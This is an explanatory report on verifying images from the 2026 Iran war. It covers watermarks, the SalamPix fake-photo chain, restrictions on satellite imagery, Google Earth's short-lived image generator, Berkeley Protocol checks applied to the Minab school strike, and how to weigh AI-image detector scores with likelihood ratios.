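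A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed content since. It doesn't show that the caption is true or that the scene wasn't staged. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a generated image. In September 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

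When a defence ministry digitally signs an image, readers can be confident that the ministry published it. This protects them from impostors, but in an argument about a strike, the ministry's own account is usually what is disputed. A signature made by the drone's camera at the moment of recording, with a list of every later edit, would be much more informative.

### How SynthID watermarks work

A watermark like SynthID can be invisible to people and still easy for software to detect. In a simple version, the generator adds 1 to the brightness of half the pixels and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret pattern. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so nobody would notice the change. The detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, reverses the sign wherever the pattern subtracted 1, and averages the results. This average is close to 1 for a marked picture and close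 to 0 for an unmarked one, because without the pattern the differences nearly cancel.

The detector is more reliable on images with more pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50 units, chance shifts the detector's score by about 50/√N for an image of N pixels. With a million pixels, that shift is 0.05, so chance is very unlikely to produce a score of 1. In a crop of 100 by 100 pixels, it is 0.5, and about one unmarked crop in 44 would score 1 or more.

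SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a pair of neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One adds a watermark and the other detects it, and Google trains them on cropped, resized, recoloured and compressed pictures so the mark survives ordinary handling. Heavy editing can still destroy it. Other companies' generators may use a different mark or none, even where a law requires one, so a picture without a SynthID mark could still be AI-generated.

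The watermark shows that a Google model produced or processed the file, but not how much of the scene is AI-generated. The pilot in Kuwait, for example, was apparently real. Someone could also make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with a Google tool, then cite the watermark as proof that the whole scene is fake.

### How the SalamPix pictures reached German newsrooms

In early March 2026, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database because it suspected that some were made with AI. They came from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), reports that SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the pictures to the German databases dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. *Der Spiegel* got them from these databases. *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*,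 *Stern* and DW itself were also affected, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*.

*Der Spiegel* had a forensics company, Neuramancer, examine five of the pictures. Neuramancer judged three to be probably AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier, Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, had traces of the AI tool Flux 2. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, appeared to have no traces of AI.

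An Iranian photographer admitted putting pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards into the agency's system without labelling them, so the record of origin was already false when the pictures left Iran. Abaca then accepted them without catching the problem. According to Kaptur, agencies vet a supplier once and then treat everything it sends as verified. Abaca knew who had sent each picture but evidently didn't know who had made it. Its chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had been sloppy, but Abaca's check on incoming pictures should have caught such lapses.

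The later links in the chain mostly relied on the earlier ones. German courts generally allow publishers to trust material from a recognised agency without rechecking it, unless they have a concrete reason for doubt. The number of images makes this reliance hard to avoid. ANP handles about 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies. Checking each for ten seconds would take 167 hours, the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. But only a small share of those images come from a war in a country that has shut out most foreign reporters, and an agency could check those individually.

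Three German databases held one of these pictures, but all three copies came from Abaca, so they were no stronger as evidence than one. An editor who found all three might have thought the picture well supported. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice warned against the same mistake with press reports that share a source.

The fakes came to light after the Belgian agency Belga tipped off ANP, which ran metadata and forensic checks. Some faults were visible to the naked eye. In a Tehran street scene that DW had received, the writing on a wall and a car was not in any language, and a building's walls bulged. The German databases blocked SalamPix, and many agencies told their clients to stop using its pictures.

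It isn't clear that the Revolutionary Guards were behind all the fakes. One supposedly showed Iranian security forces shooting at protesters, which the Guards would hardly have wanted to spread. Baig and Kietzmann also found signs of AI in a SalamPix picture of a protest in November 2022, more than three years before anyone blocked the agency. Somebody may have made the fakes just to sell them. The block also doesn't show that every SalamPix picture is fake, since the picture of the schoolgirls passed checks. A newsroom can sensibly drop a whole supplier, but an investigator who needs one of its pictures as evidence should trace that picture separately.

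Kaptur reports that some German magazines have since asked agencies to take full liability for any fakes. That would give agencies more reason to check images before accepting them, but publishers would have less reason to check them too. In a survey Kaptur cites, 23.6% of media outlets had published AI-generated content by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier.

### Limits on commercial satellite images

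Investigators lost much of their access to satellite archives during the Iran war. On 6 March 2026, Planet Labs began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks, as AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reported, and widened it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. On 4 April it said it would withhold the images indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, according to Shakil (2026) for Reuters. It would still release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

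Planet's explanation changed. In March, it said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied personnel and civilians. Planet and its larger competitor Vantor denied acting on government orders, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. In an April email to customers, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), Planet said the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". Vantor, which had also restricted access, told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policies.

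The government is the companies' largest customer, so its request carries weight even though compliance is voluntary. It can also legally order licensed American operators to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control, but it has never formally done so. Under a 2020 update to the rules, such limits should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. The government may have avoided meeting that requirement by asking instead of ordering.

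The security concern is reasonable, since a fresh picture of an airbase shows where the aircraft are parked. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves this problem and that he wasn't sure the indefinite hold did. He is probably right about aircraft and troops. The government has a better argument for withholding images of fixed targets, because even a month-old image could show Iran which radars it had missed. In May, however, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, and several outlets reported that they were getting them from China. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

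The restrictions did more obvious harm to outside investigators. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. Even Planet's original four-day delay was longer than that. The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where satellite images help people assess civilian harm (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026). Abdel-Ghani writes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) that without sharp images, investigators struggle to identify the type of building destroyed and the weapon used.

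Access has partly returned. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet was lifting restrictions on its Middle East archive, and Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, put the number of reopened images at about 250,000. Apollo Mapping, an American image reseller, said in its 6 October *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas closed to customers had shrunk considerably in recent weeks. In a November *New York Times* opinion piece, summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs still described access to Planet's images of the region as only partly restored. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan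 to regulate satellite companies that work for the government, and such a plan could make future restrictions easier to impose.

An investigator who finds no matching image should record the date of the search and repeat it later, because an image that nobody can check at first may become easy to check.

### Google Earth's image generator

Google launched its short-lived Google Earth image generator on 30 July 2026. A user could zoom in on a place, press "create image", type a description and get a picture within seconds. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google Launches New Satellite Image AI Tool, Alarming Researchers* (2026), the tool ran on Google's Nano Banana 2 model and built on Google Earth's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google suggested using it to plan buildings or to see Pompeii before the eruption.

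Within hours, researchers had used Google Earth's AI to make images of bomb craters, fires and crowds of refugees. Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, added a nuclear reactor that doesn't exist, according to *Google Earth AI controversy* (Combs, 2026). In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Matt Korda put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and warned that a government accused of bombing a school could generate a competing image showing suspicious tunnels under the school.

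Such a picture would be harder to expose than one that was entirely fabricated. The roads, coastline and neighbouring buildings would be real, so anyone checking the location would find a match. Comparing the picture with a dated image from an operator's archive would be a much better test, but investigators had only just begun to regain access to those archives for the Middle East.

Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every picture carried a SynthID watermark, which anyone could check with its Gemini app or Lens. Korda wrote that researchers quickly disproved the claim about checking. The pictures of craters and refugees suggest that the blocking was weak too. Korda also objected that Google was leaving the checking to readers, few of whom would test a picture before sharing it.

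On 31 July, Google said it was temporarily "rolling back" the feature while it worked on stronger guardrails. It is unclear what those will be or when the feature will return. Removing the button makes forgery slightly less convenient, but a forger can still take a screenshot of Google Earth and edit it with another AI tool. The false picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, an AI-altered Google Earth image, circulated months before the button existed.

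## Checking an image against independent evidence

Investigators can often trace a picture only to an anonymous post. They can still check what it shows against evidence that its publisher doesn't control, such as another company's satellite images or the position of the sun. The standard guide to this work is the Berkeley Protocol, which OHCHR wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley.

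### Planning the check and preserving the picture

Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators start with a written plan and a clear research question. They record which facts they have established and which they are only assuming, and they may decide in advance what would count as incriminating or exonerating. For an image used to justify a strike, they would write down which findings would refute the claim about what it shows before they start searching, because someone who decides this afterward can explain away almost any mismatch.

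The investigator then saves the image, because platforms often remove graphic material. The minimum for use in court is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. The investigator should also save the image file with its hash. Saving an image rarely shows that it is false, but it can reveal that a publisher has quietly replaced one version with another.

### Finding the place

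Geolocation means establishing where an image was taken by matching its features to a known place. A palm tree and a flat roof would fit many towns on the Gulf, so investigators look for unusual combinations, such as the spacing of several power poles beside a bent wall.

Lines of sight can then fix the camera's position. If a pole in the photograph stands exactly in front of a building's left corner, the camera was on the straight line that runs through both on a map. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. Everything else in the photograph should then appear where it would when viewed from that point.

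If a picture lacks a permanent feature that would have been in view at the claimed location, the location is wrong, unless the feature was built after the picture was taken or demolished before. A missing car or awning means little. A good match is weaker evidence than a clear mismatch, because a forger can start from a real picture of the right place.

### Dating the picture

Checking the date and time of a picture, which the Berkeley Protocol calls chronolocation, usually starts with shadows. On level ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e), where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. In Minab on 28 February, the day of the school strike, the sun was about 51° high at 10:45 a.m. and 55° high an hour later. A 10-metre pole's shadow would have shortened from about 8 metres to 7 in that hour, a difference that could easily be lost in a blurry video. But its direction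 would have changed by about 24°. That is much easier to see, and if the shadow points the wrong way for the claimed hour, the caption is wrong.

Shadows can't establish the year, and they usually leave two possible dates within it. For example, the sun follows almost the same path over Minab in mid-October as at the end of February. Weather records can help choose between the dates, since a picture of a dry street under a clear sky could not be from a day of heavy rain. Construction can help narrow down the year. A wall has separated the Minab school from the naval base since 2016 at the latest, so an aerial picture without it is not from 2026.

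Checking the date is enough to expose many false war images, without any need to measure shadows. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, traced a video said to show a CIA headquarters burning in Dubai to a 2015 fire at a residential building in Sharjah.

### Comparing it with other images, including radar

The next check is to find another image of the same place from a different source. After militants attacked Niamey airport in Niger, pictures circulated of the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor compared them with its own images and concluded that they were fake, as Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*. An image of an intact building refutes a picture of its destruction only if the image was taken after the supposed destruction and before anyone had time to rebuild.

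Investigators should also look for inconsistencies within the image. *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (De Graaf, 2026) describes a fake satellite image of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in which every explosion was at nearly the same stage. Real explosions would have been at different stages unless they had all gone off at the same time.

Radar satellites provide a check that works at night and through cloud or smoke, because they send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites supply free images of most places every 6 to 12 days. A standing wall usually gives a strong echo because the pulse bounces off the ground and then off the wall, back towards the satellite. When the building collapses, that echo weakens or scatters. If a picture shows a row of flattened warehouses but the echoes are the same before and after the strike, the picture is probably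 false.

Sentinel-1 radar is too coarse to show a hole in a roof, because it distinguishes details only down to about 5 by 20 metres. A changed radar echo is weaker evidence than an unchanged one, since rain or moved shipping containers can alter the echo. The Berkeley Protocol's verification chapter has no separate step for radar, but investigators can treat a radar image as one more image to compare.

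### Identifying the weapon and asking witnesses

Identifying the weapon can sometimes link the damage to whoever caused it. Investigators compare the weapon's shape in flight, its fragments and the crater with reference material, then find out which forces have that weapon. A fragment from a different weapon would count against the identification, as would damage far too small for the supposed warhead. Fragments are easy to move, so a photograph of one where it landed, with recognisable surroundings, is better evidence than a close-up of one on a table.

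Investigators should ask witnesses what they saw and heard before showing them the picture, since witnesses who have seen it may describe the picture instead of the event. If several people who have not spoken to each other agree that a building is still standing, there is good reason to doubt a picture that shows it in ruins. One witness's mistake about the hour is not enough to reject the picture. Contacting witnesses can endanger them, so investigators have to consider that risk before sending the first message.

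### Stating how confident the finding is

Under the Berkeley Protocol, a written report should identify gaps and uncertainties that might affect its findings. Its chapter on reporting has no scale for confidence, so investigators have to choose one. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. Without such definitions, one reader may take "likely" to mean slightly better than even and another may take it to mean nearly certain.

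Each claim needs its own confidence level. An investigator may be almost certain where a video was filmed, fairly sure of the date and unable to tell who fired. For numbers, a range shows the uncertainty. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the Minab death toll between 157 and 168. The lower figure is the number of victims Airwars has identified, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

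### Whether the Berkeley Protocol covers AI

OHCHR released an advance version of the protocol in 2020 and the final edition, including the chapter *Investigation Process* (2022), in June 2022. About two months later, the public release of Stable Diffusion let people generate pictures on their own computers. OHCHR does not appear to have updated the protocol for AI since then.

The cover of the protocol's advance version is a deepfake satellite image, which shows that the problem was known at the time. Investigators who follow the protocol may send a file for forensic examination to find out whether someone has altered it, but the verification chapter has no specific check for generated images.

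The omission matters less than it might seem, because a shadow that points the wrong way refutes a caption whether a person or a model made the picture. But five consistent pictures of unknown origin deserve less trust now than in 2020, when forging five matching views of an explosion took a lot of work. A model can now produce them in minutes.

### The false picture of the base in Qatar

In the first days of the Iran war, the *Tehran Times* posted false "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar. Chopra reports that the manipulated picture drew millions of views as it spread in several languages. Social media users said the site was Al Udeid, the US air base outside Doha.

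The "before" view showed the US Fifth Fleet's naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not Al Udeid, which is about 140 kilometres away. De Graaf matched it to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, in which the vehicles were in the same positions.

Parked cars are good evidence because they move so often. If a row has 20 spaces, each full half the time independently of the others, the chance that two unrelated days would show the same pattern is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Real car parks are less random because some cars stay for weeks, but a match across the base is still very strong evidence that both pictures came from the same exposure.

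That match refuted the caption, but it left open whether the "after" view was a real picture of damage in Bahrain. A row of cars was in the same positions as in the Google Earth image from a year earlier, whereas a genuine new photograph would have shown a different arrangement. Summers also found buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" view that were missing from the "before" view, and de Graaf saw that other buildings had changed shape. A missile can't add buildings, and it is very unlikely that several were built while the cars stayed in place.

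Summers then ran the picture through Google's watermark checker, which found that Google AI had generated "all or part" of it. This is consistent with an AI edit of a real satellite image. The comparison of the buildings identifies the altered part, which the watermark result does not, and would have exposed the picture even without a watermark.

Iran had nevertheless attacked both bases. According to Summers, Al Jazeera reported on 1 March that two ballistic missiles had struck Al Udeid. Genuine satellite images showed damage to the base in Bahrain, including to the white dome that appears in the fake picture, though the details of the damage differed from those in the fake. Because the picture is fake, it can't be used as evidence that a radar in Qatar was destroyed, but it doesn't show that Iran missed either base. Determining whether a missile damaged a radar in Qatar requires other evidence.

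### The painted aircraft

Another false satellite picture from the same period appeared to show three fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian airbase, with a crater where the middle one had been. Captions claimed that the United States had bombed a decoy. One Facebook post on 6 March drew more than 224,000 reactions, according to Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*. The analyst Tal Hagin flagged the image as AI-generated, and the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. Google's checker found a watermark and highlighted the entire image as generated.

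The caption also claimed that CENTCOM had published footage of the attack, which anyone could have checked by looking for the footage on CENTCOM's account. The picture is not evidence for or against Iran having painted decoys, though armies do use them and Iran may have painted some.

### Who fired at Minab

On 7 March 2026, President Trump said that the strike on the Minab school "was done by Iran" because Iranian munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". This claim is testable because a stray Iranian missile would probably have made a single impact in an odd place, and its fragments would not be American.

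Investigators began with the time of the strike and the pattern of damage. Al Jazeera (2026) reported that satellite images from that day showed the school intact at 10:23 a.m., while Iranian sources said a missile had hit it by 10:45. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used images from Planet to show that the strike also hit a clinic and other buildings near the school. Three independent experts confirmed NPR's analysis. The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the *New York Times* counted at least six damaged Revolutionary Guard buildings and that the *Washington Post* later found damage at at least 11 sites across the area.

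The best evidence of the weapon is a seven-second video of a missile hitting the compound beside the school, which Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, posted on 8 March. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) describes how the investigative group Bellingcat checked the video. Researchers compared the trees, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images by hand, and confirmed that the camera was pointing towards the school. They also checked the shadows against the time of the strikes, and looked for signs of AI but found none. Frankel, reporting for the Associated Press, described a separate geolocation based on a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles.

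The video was too poor to identify the missile precisely, but the weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis said in OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) that it was consistent with a Tomahawk. Eight munitions experts told the *Washington Post* that it appeared to be one, judging by its shape. Iranian state television then showed missile fragments near the school, and the *New York Times* found a US Defense Department code on them.

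Trump replied on 9 March that Iran "also has some Tomahawks". FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* quotes Mark Cancian, a defence analyst in Washington, who said Iran has none. According to Cancian, the only other countries that use the missile are the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands, none of which was fighting in the war. When Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe asked the White House for evidence, a spokesperson pointed them to Trump's own remarks.

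| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of the intact school at 10:23 | The strike came later that day | Who attacked |
| Damage to many buildings on and around the base | An aimed attack, not one stray missile | Whether it was American or Israeli |
| General Dan Caine's statement that early US strikes focused on the south, and Israel's mostly on the north | American forces were attacking this region | Whether they attacked this compound |
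| The location and shadows in the Mehr video | A missile hit the compound beside the school that day | What hit the school |
| The missile's shape | It was probably a Tomahawk | Who fired it |
| The list of countries with Tomahawks | The United States fired it | A secret transfer, for which there is no evidence |
| Fragments with a Defense Department code | An American weapon landed at or near the school | Whether anyone had moved the fragments |

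The evidence is weakest in connecting the strike on the compound to the damage at the school. The filmed missile hit a building other than the school, probably the clinic, while smoke was already rising from near the school. Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research, concluded only that the school had probably been hit in the same attack.

Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* describes two later videos, one showing the area around the school being hit and the other showing Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings on the base. Shadows suggested a gap between the strikes. MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab* (2026), a company blog's summary of Bellingcat's findings, puts it at roughly an hour. That gap makes it a little less obvious that all the hits belonged to one attack. But for Trump's account to be right, a stray Iranian missile would have had to fall on the school the same morning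 that American missiles were destroying the buildings around it. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* also rejected the claim that Iran was responsible.

By mid-March, the public evidence indicated that the United States was very likely responsible. US military investigators had reached a similar preliminary view by 5 March, according to unnamed US officials cited by Reuters. The investigators' view deserves extra weight because it implicated their own side, but outsiders cannot check it because the Pentagon has not published the findings.

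### Where the method runs out

The case about Minab was weaker than the number of news organisations that agreed suggests. Bellingcat, the Associated Press and the *Washington Post* all studied the same Mehr video. Their agreement makes a mistake about a wall or a missile's shape less likely, but a good forgery could have fooled them all. The satellite images gave better protection against forgery because Mehr had no control over them. Reuters, the Associated Press, CBS and the *Wall Street Journal* also cited unnamed US officials on the inquiry's early findings, but some of them may have relied on the same officials.

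Analysts can also disagree about the same footage. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that news organisations drew conflicting conclusions from the same videos after the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023. The Associated Press amended its visual investigation when new footage emerged, but kept its broader assessment. Publishers should therefore date early findings and be ready to revise them.

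Lack of access weakened the physical evidence from Minab. No independent agency had reached the site by early March, and the arms specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones told Reuters that someone would need to examine the missile's remnants to settle responsibility more definitively. Outsiders had only photographs of fragments that Iranian state television had chosen to show. The photographs could not rule out that someone had carried a fragment over from the base next door. Planet's delays in releasing images also made later checks harder.

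The available footage may also be unrepresentative. The main videos of the missiles came from Mehr and Iran's foreign ministry, neither of which had any reason to publish a video of an Iranian missile going astray. Abu-Fadel reports that Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said far less open-source footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. The Berkeley Protocol warns that people with poor internet access and women who share a relative's phone appear less often in online material. A count based on videos will therefore miss more attacks in remote villages than in cities, and investigators should not assume that an attack without footage had no victims.

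A picture can pass every check in this section and still be false in the detail that matters. Henk van Ess describes "hybrid" images that are authentic except for one altered detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. The street, shadows and weather would all be right. Only an unaltered copy, another picture of the same soldier or a witness is likely to reveal that the badge was changed.

Independent images cannot show what a commander knew. Satellite pictures establish that the Minab school had been separate from the base for years, so officers could have found this out, but the pictures do not show whether anyone told them. The UN fact-finding mission's finding of recklessness, reported in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), therefore needs support from other evidence, such as messages, target logs or testimony.

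Outside researchers identified the missile within days from public material, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was wrong on that point when he said on 10 March that open source is "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". His claim is stronger on the question of why officers chose the building, but the records that could explain their decision belong to his own department, which has not released them.

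## Weighing the result of detection software

Matching shadows and walls can take an investigator days, while detection software gives an answer in seconds, usually as a score between 0 and 1. A high score is supposed to mean that AI made the image. How much the score adds to the other evidence depends on how often the software is wrong about images like the one in dispute.

### What the software measures

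A detector sorts images into real and fake by statistical traces that, unlike a watermark, generators leave by accident. Developers train it on thousands of labelled examples of both. Some detectors respond to visible faults, such as a road that stops abruptly or a patch of forest that appears twice. Others analyse an image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness changes across it. Many older generators built a large image by enlarging a small one, which left regular patterns in the fine detail that software can measure even when people can't see them.

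Real satellite images can have similar faults. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SFNet* that correcting an image for the shape of the terrain can distort objects and leave shadows that resemble traces of AI generation. Detectors may also mistake genuine images for fakes if the images were saved in JPEG AI, a format that compresses pictures with a neural network, according to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024).

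A detector gives one answer for the whole image. A localisation tool marks the pixels that it classes as altered, so it is better suited to a real photograph with one added launcher. To test such a tool, researchers need a mask, which is a map of exactly which pixels they changed when they made the fake. They then compare the tool's marks with the mask, often using pixel F1, a version of the score that Li and colleagues used for building maps:

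F1 = 2 × (altered pixels the tool marked) / (all pixels it marked + all altered pixels)

If a forger altered 1,000 pixels and the tool marked 1,000, of which only 266 had been altered, the tool would score 0.266.

### The Oak Ridge tests

In November 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States released a collection of 18,410 aerial and satellite images for testing both kinds of software (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026, *GDD*). They took the real images from six existing collections and made wholly synthetic ones with eight recent generators. They also made 2,410 altered images, some by copying and pasting and others with AI.

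They trained five detectors on part of the collection and tested them in three ways. The easiest test used new images from the same real sources and generators as the training set. A harder one used 1,000 fakes from three generators not represented in the training set. The hardest paired the same fakes with 1,000 real images from three collections also not used in training. The table gives the share of images each detector classified correctly.

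| Detector | Familiar sources and generators | New generators | New generators and new real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DINOv3-based | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The two harder tests use the same fakes, so any difference between their results comes from the real images. Co-Spy correctly labelled 89% of real images from familiar collections but only 54% from new ones. In one of the new collections, it wrongly labelled 272 of 333 real satellite images as fake. The real images it most often got wrong there included cloudy scenes, low-contrast scenes and landscapes without buildings or trees. Pictures of strikes in deserts may well have the same features.

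A simple adjustment to an image can change a detector's result. When Arndt and colleagues increased the contrast of those 333 images, AIDE's false alarms fell from 100 to 81, but the DINOv3-based detector's rose from 40 to 44.

The localisation tool TruFor did much worse on unfamiliar material. After training on an older dataset, FLDCF, it scored 0.951 on that dataset and 0.266 on the new one. FLDCF's makers used AI to refill random patches with roughly what was there before, which is very different from adding an object to deceive someone. TruFor's score on the new images rose to 0.795 after Arndt and colleagues trained it on similar ones. That figure is probably still optimistic for a real case, because they haven't yet built a localisation test with unfamiliar sources and kinds of alteration.

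All the fakes in the detector tests were wholly synthetic, but the false picture of the base in Qatar was a real satellite image that someone had edited with AI. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would do on that picture.

### Why a high score on one dataset misleads

Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, reported that one detector correctly classified 95.11% of satellite images and another 87.02%. He combined about 138,000 images from two datasets, DM-AER and FSI, and set aside 5% for the final test. The detectors had not trained on those images, but they had trained on thousands of others from the same sources, with fakes from the same two families of generator. The test therefore measured their accuracy on images similar to their training data.

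Arndt and colleagues show that such a score may be a poor guide to accuracy on other images. After training on FSI, AIDE had an accuracy of 1.00 on the FSI test images but 0.48 on the new Oak Ridge images, slightly worse than chance. After training on DM-AER, it scored 1.00 on that dataset and 0.54 on the new images. Arndt and colleagues didn't test Yerzhanuly's own detectors, which might have done better.

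A detector can do well on a single dataset by picking up features that have nothing to do with generation. If every real image came from Google Earth and every fake from one generator, the detector might learn to recognise Google Earth's compression. The fakes may also be too easy to detect. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports blurred textures, warped objects and website logos in older collections.

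A detector can also be less accurate on images from generators newer than those it was designed for. Qi and colleagues tested a detector designed around the traces of older generators. It identified 100% of images correctly when the fakes came from an older generator, but only about 70% when they came from Stable Diffusion, which works differently.

The problem extends beyond satellite images. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors of generated images perform in real-world use, and warns that a false accusation can harm a person.

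### How often a flag is right

In the hardest Oak Ridge test, the DINOv3-based detector correctly classified 93% of real images and 72% of fakes. Suppose an investigator runs it on 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake. It would flag 72 of the fakes and 63 of the 900 real images (7%), so 53% of the 135 flagged images would be fake. Co-Spy would catch more fakes, 83, but would also flag 414 real images, so about 17% of the images it flagged would be fake.

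As with the software that labels military buildings, how often the detector's flags are right depends on how common fakes are among the images it checks. If half the images were fake, 91% of the DINOv3-based detector's flags would be right. If one in 100 were fake, about 9% would be. Nobody knows what share of disputed strike pictures are fake, and it probably varies a great deal between a satellite operator's archive and an anonymous account. An examiner therefore can't turn a flag into a probability that an image is fake without assuming how common fakes are among images from that kind of source.

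### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the detector's result from that assumption. For a flag, it is:

LR = (share of fakes flagged) / (share of real images flagged)

For the DINOv3-based detector, this ratio is 0.72 / 0.07, or about 10.3, so the detector is about ten times as likely to flag a fake image as a real one. Concluding that a flagged image is therefore ten times as likely to be fake as real is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. To find the odds that a flagged image is fake, the reader has to multiply the ratio by the odds before the test. With 100 fakes and 900 real images, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 10.3 gives about 1.14 to 1, which is the same 53% as before.

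The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, suggests words to describe different ratios. The table applies these words to the exact counts from the hardest Oak Ridge test.

| Detector | Fakes flagged, of 1,000 | Real images flagged, of 1,000 | Likelihood ratio | Suggested description of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-based | 716 | 67 | 10.7 | More probable if the image is fake |
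| AIDE | 789 | 180 | 4.4 | Slightly more probable |
| SimLBR | 784 | 232 | 3.4 | Slightly more probable |
| UnivFD | 721 | 324 | 2.2 | Does not assist |
| Co-Spy | 834 | 463 | 1.8 | Does not assist |

ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from a network of European forensic institutes, would call a ratio of 2 to 10 "weak support" and one of 10 to 100 "moderate support". Whichever label applies, no detector in the table provides nearly enough evidence to establish whether an image is fake.

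Accuracy figures can understate how much less a detector's flag is worth as evidence on unfamiliar material. AIDE's accuracy fell from 0.99 in the easiest test to 0.81 in the hardest. In the easiest test, it flagged 746 of 750 fakes and 9 of 750 real images, so it was about 83 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image. On unfamiliar material, that ratio was about a nineteenth as large.

A more accurate detector can provide weaker evidence when it flags an image as fake. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 Flickr photographs and 2,000 pictures from an OpenAI generator. One detector classified about 84% of the images correctly, and its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 5. Another classified only about 54% correctly because it missed most of the fakes, but it flagged just one real photograph,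 so its likelihood ratio was about 150. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm.

The ratio also varies with the type of image. For the DINOv3-based detector, it was about 160 for fakes from the generator it recognised best and real images from the easiest collection, but about 2.5 for the hardest generator and collection. The average of 10.7 may therefore be far from the right figure for a particular picture.

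### Scores and second opinions

Users often read a detector score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the image is fake. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) notes that newsrooms and content moderators treat such scores as degrees of trust, though most research reports only how well detectors separate real from fake. To interpret a score of 0.9, an examiner needs to know how often real and fake test images receive it. If 6% of fakes and 2% of real images score about 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 3. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to calibrate audio scores, and the same reasoning applies to images.

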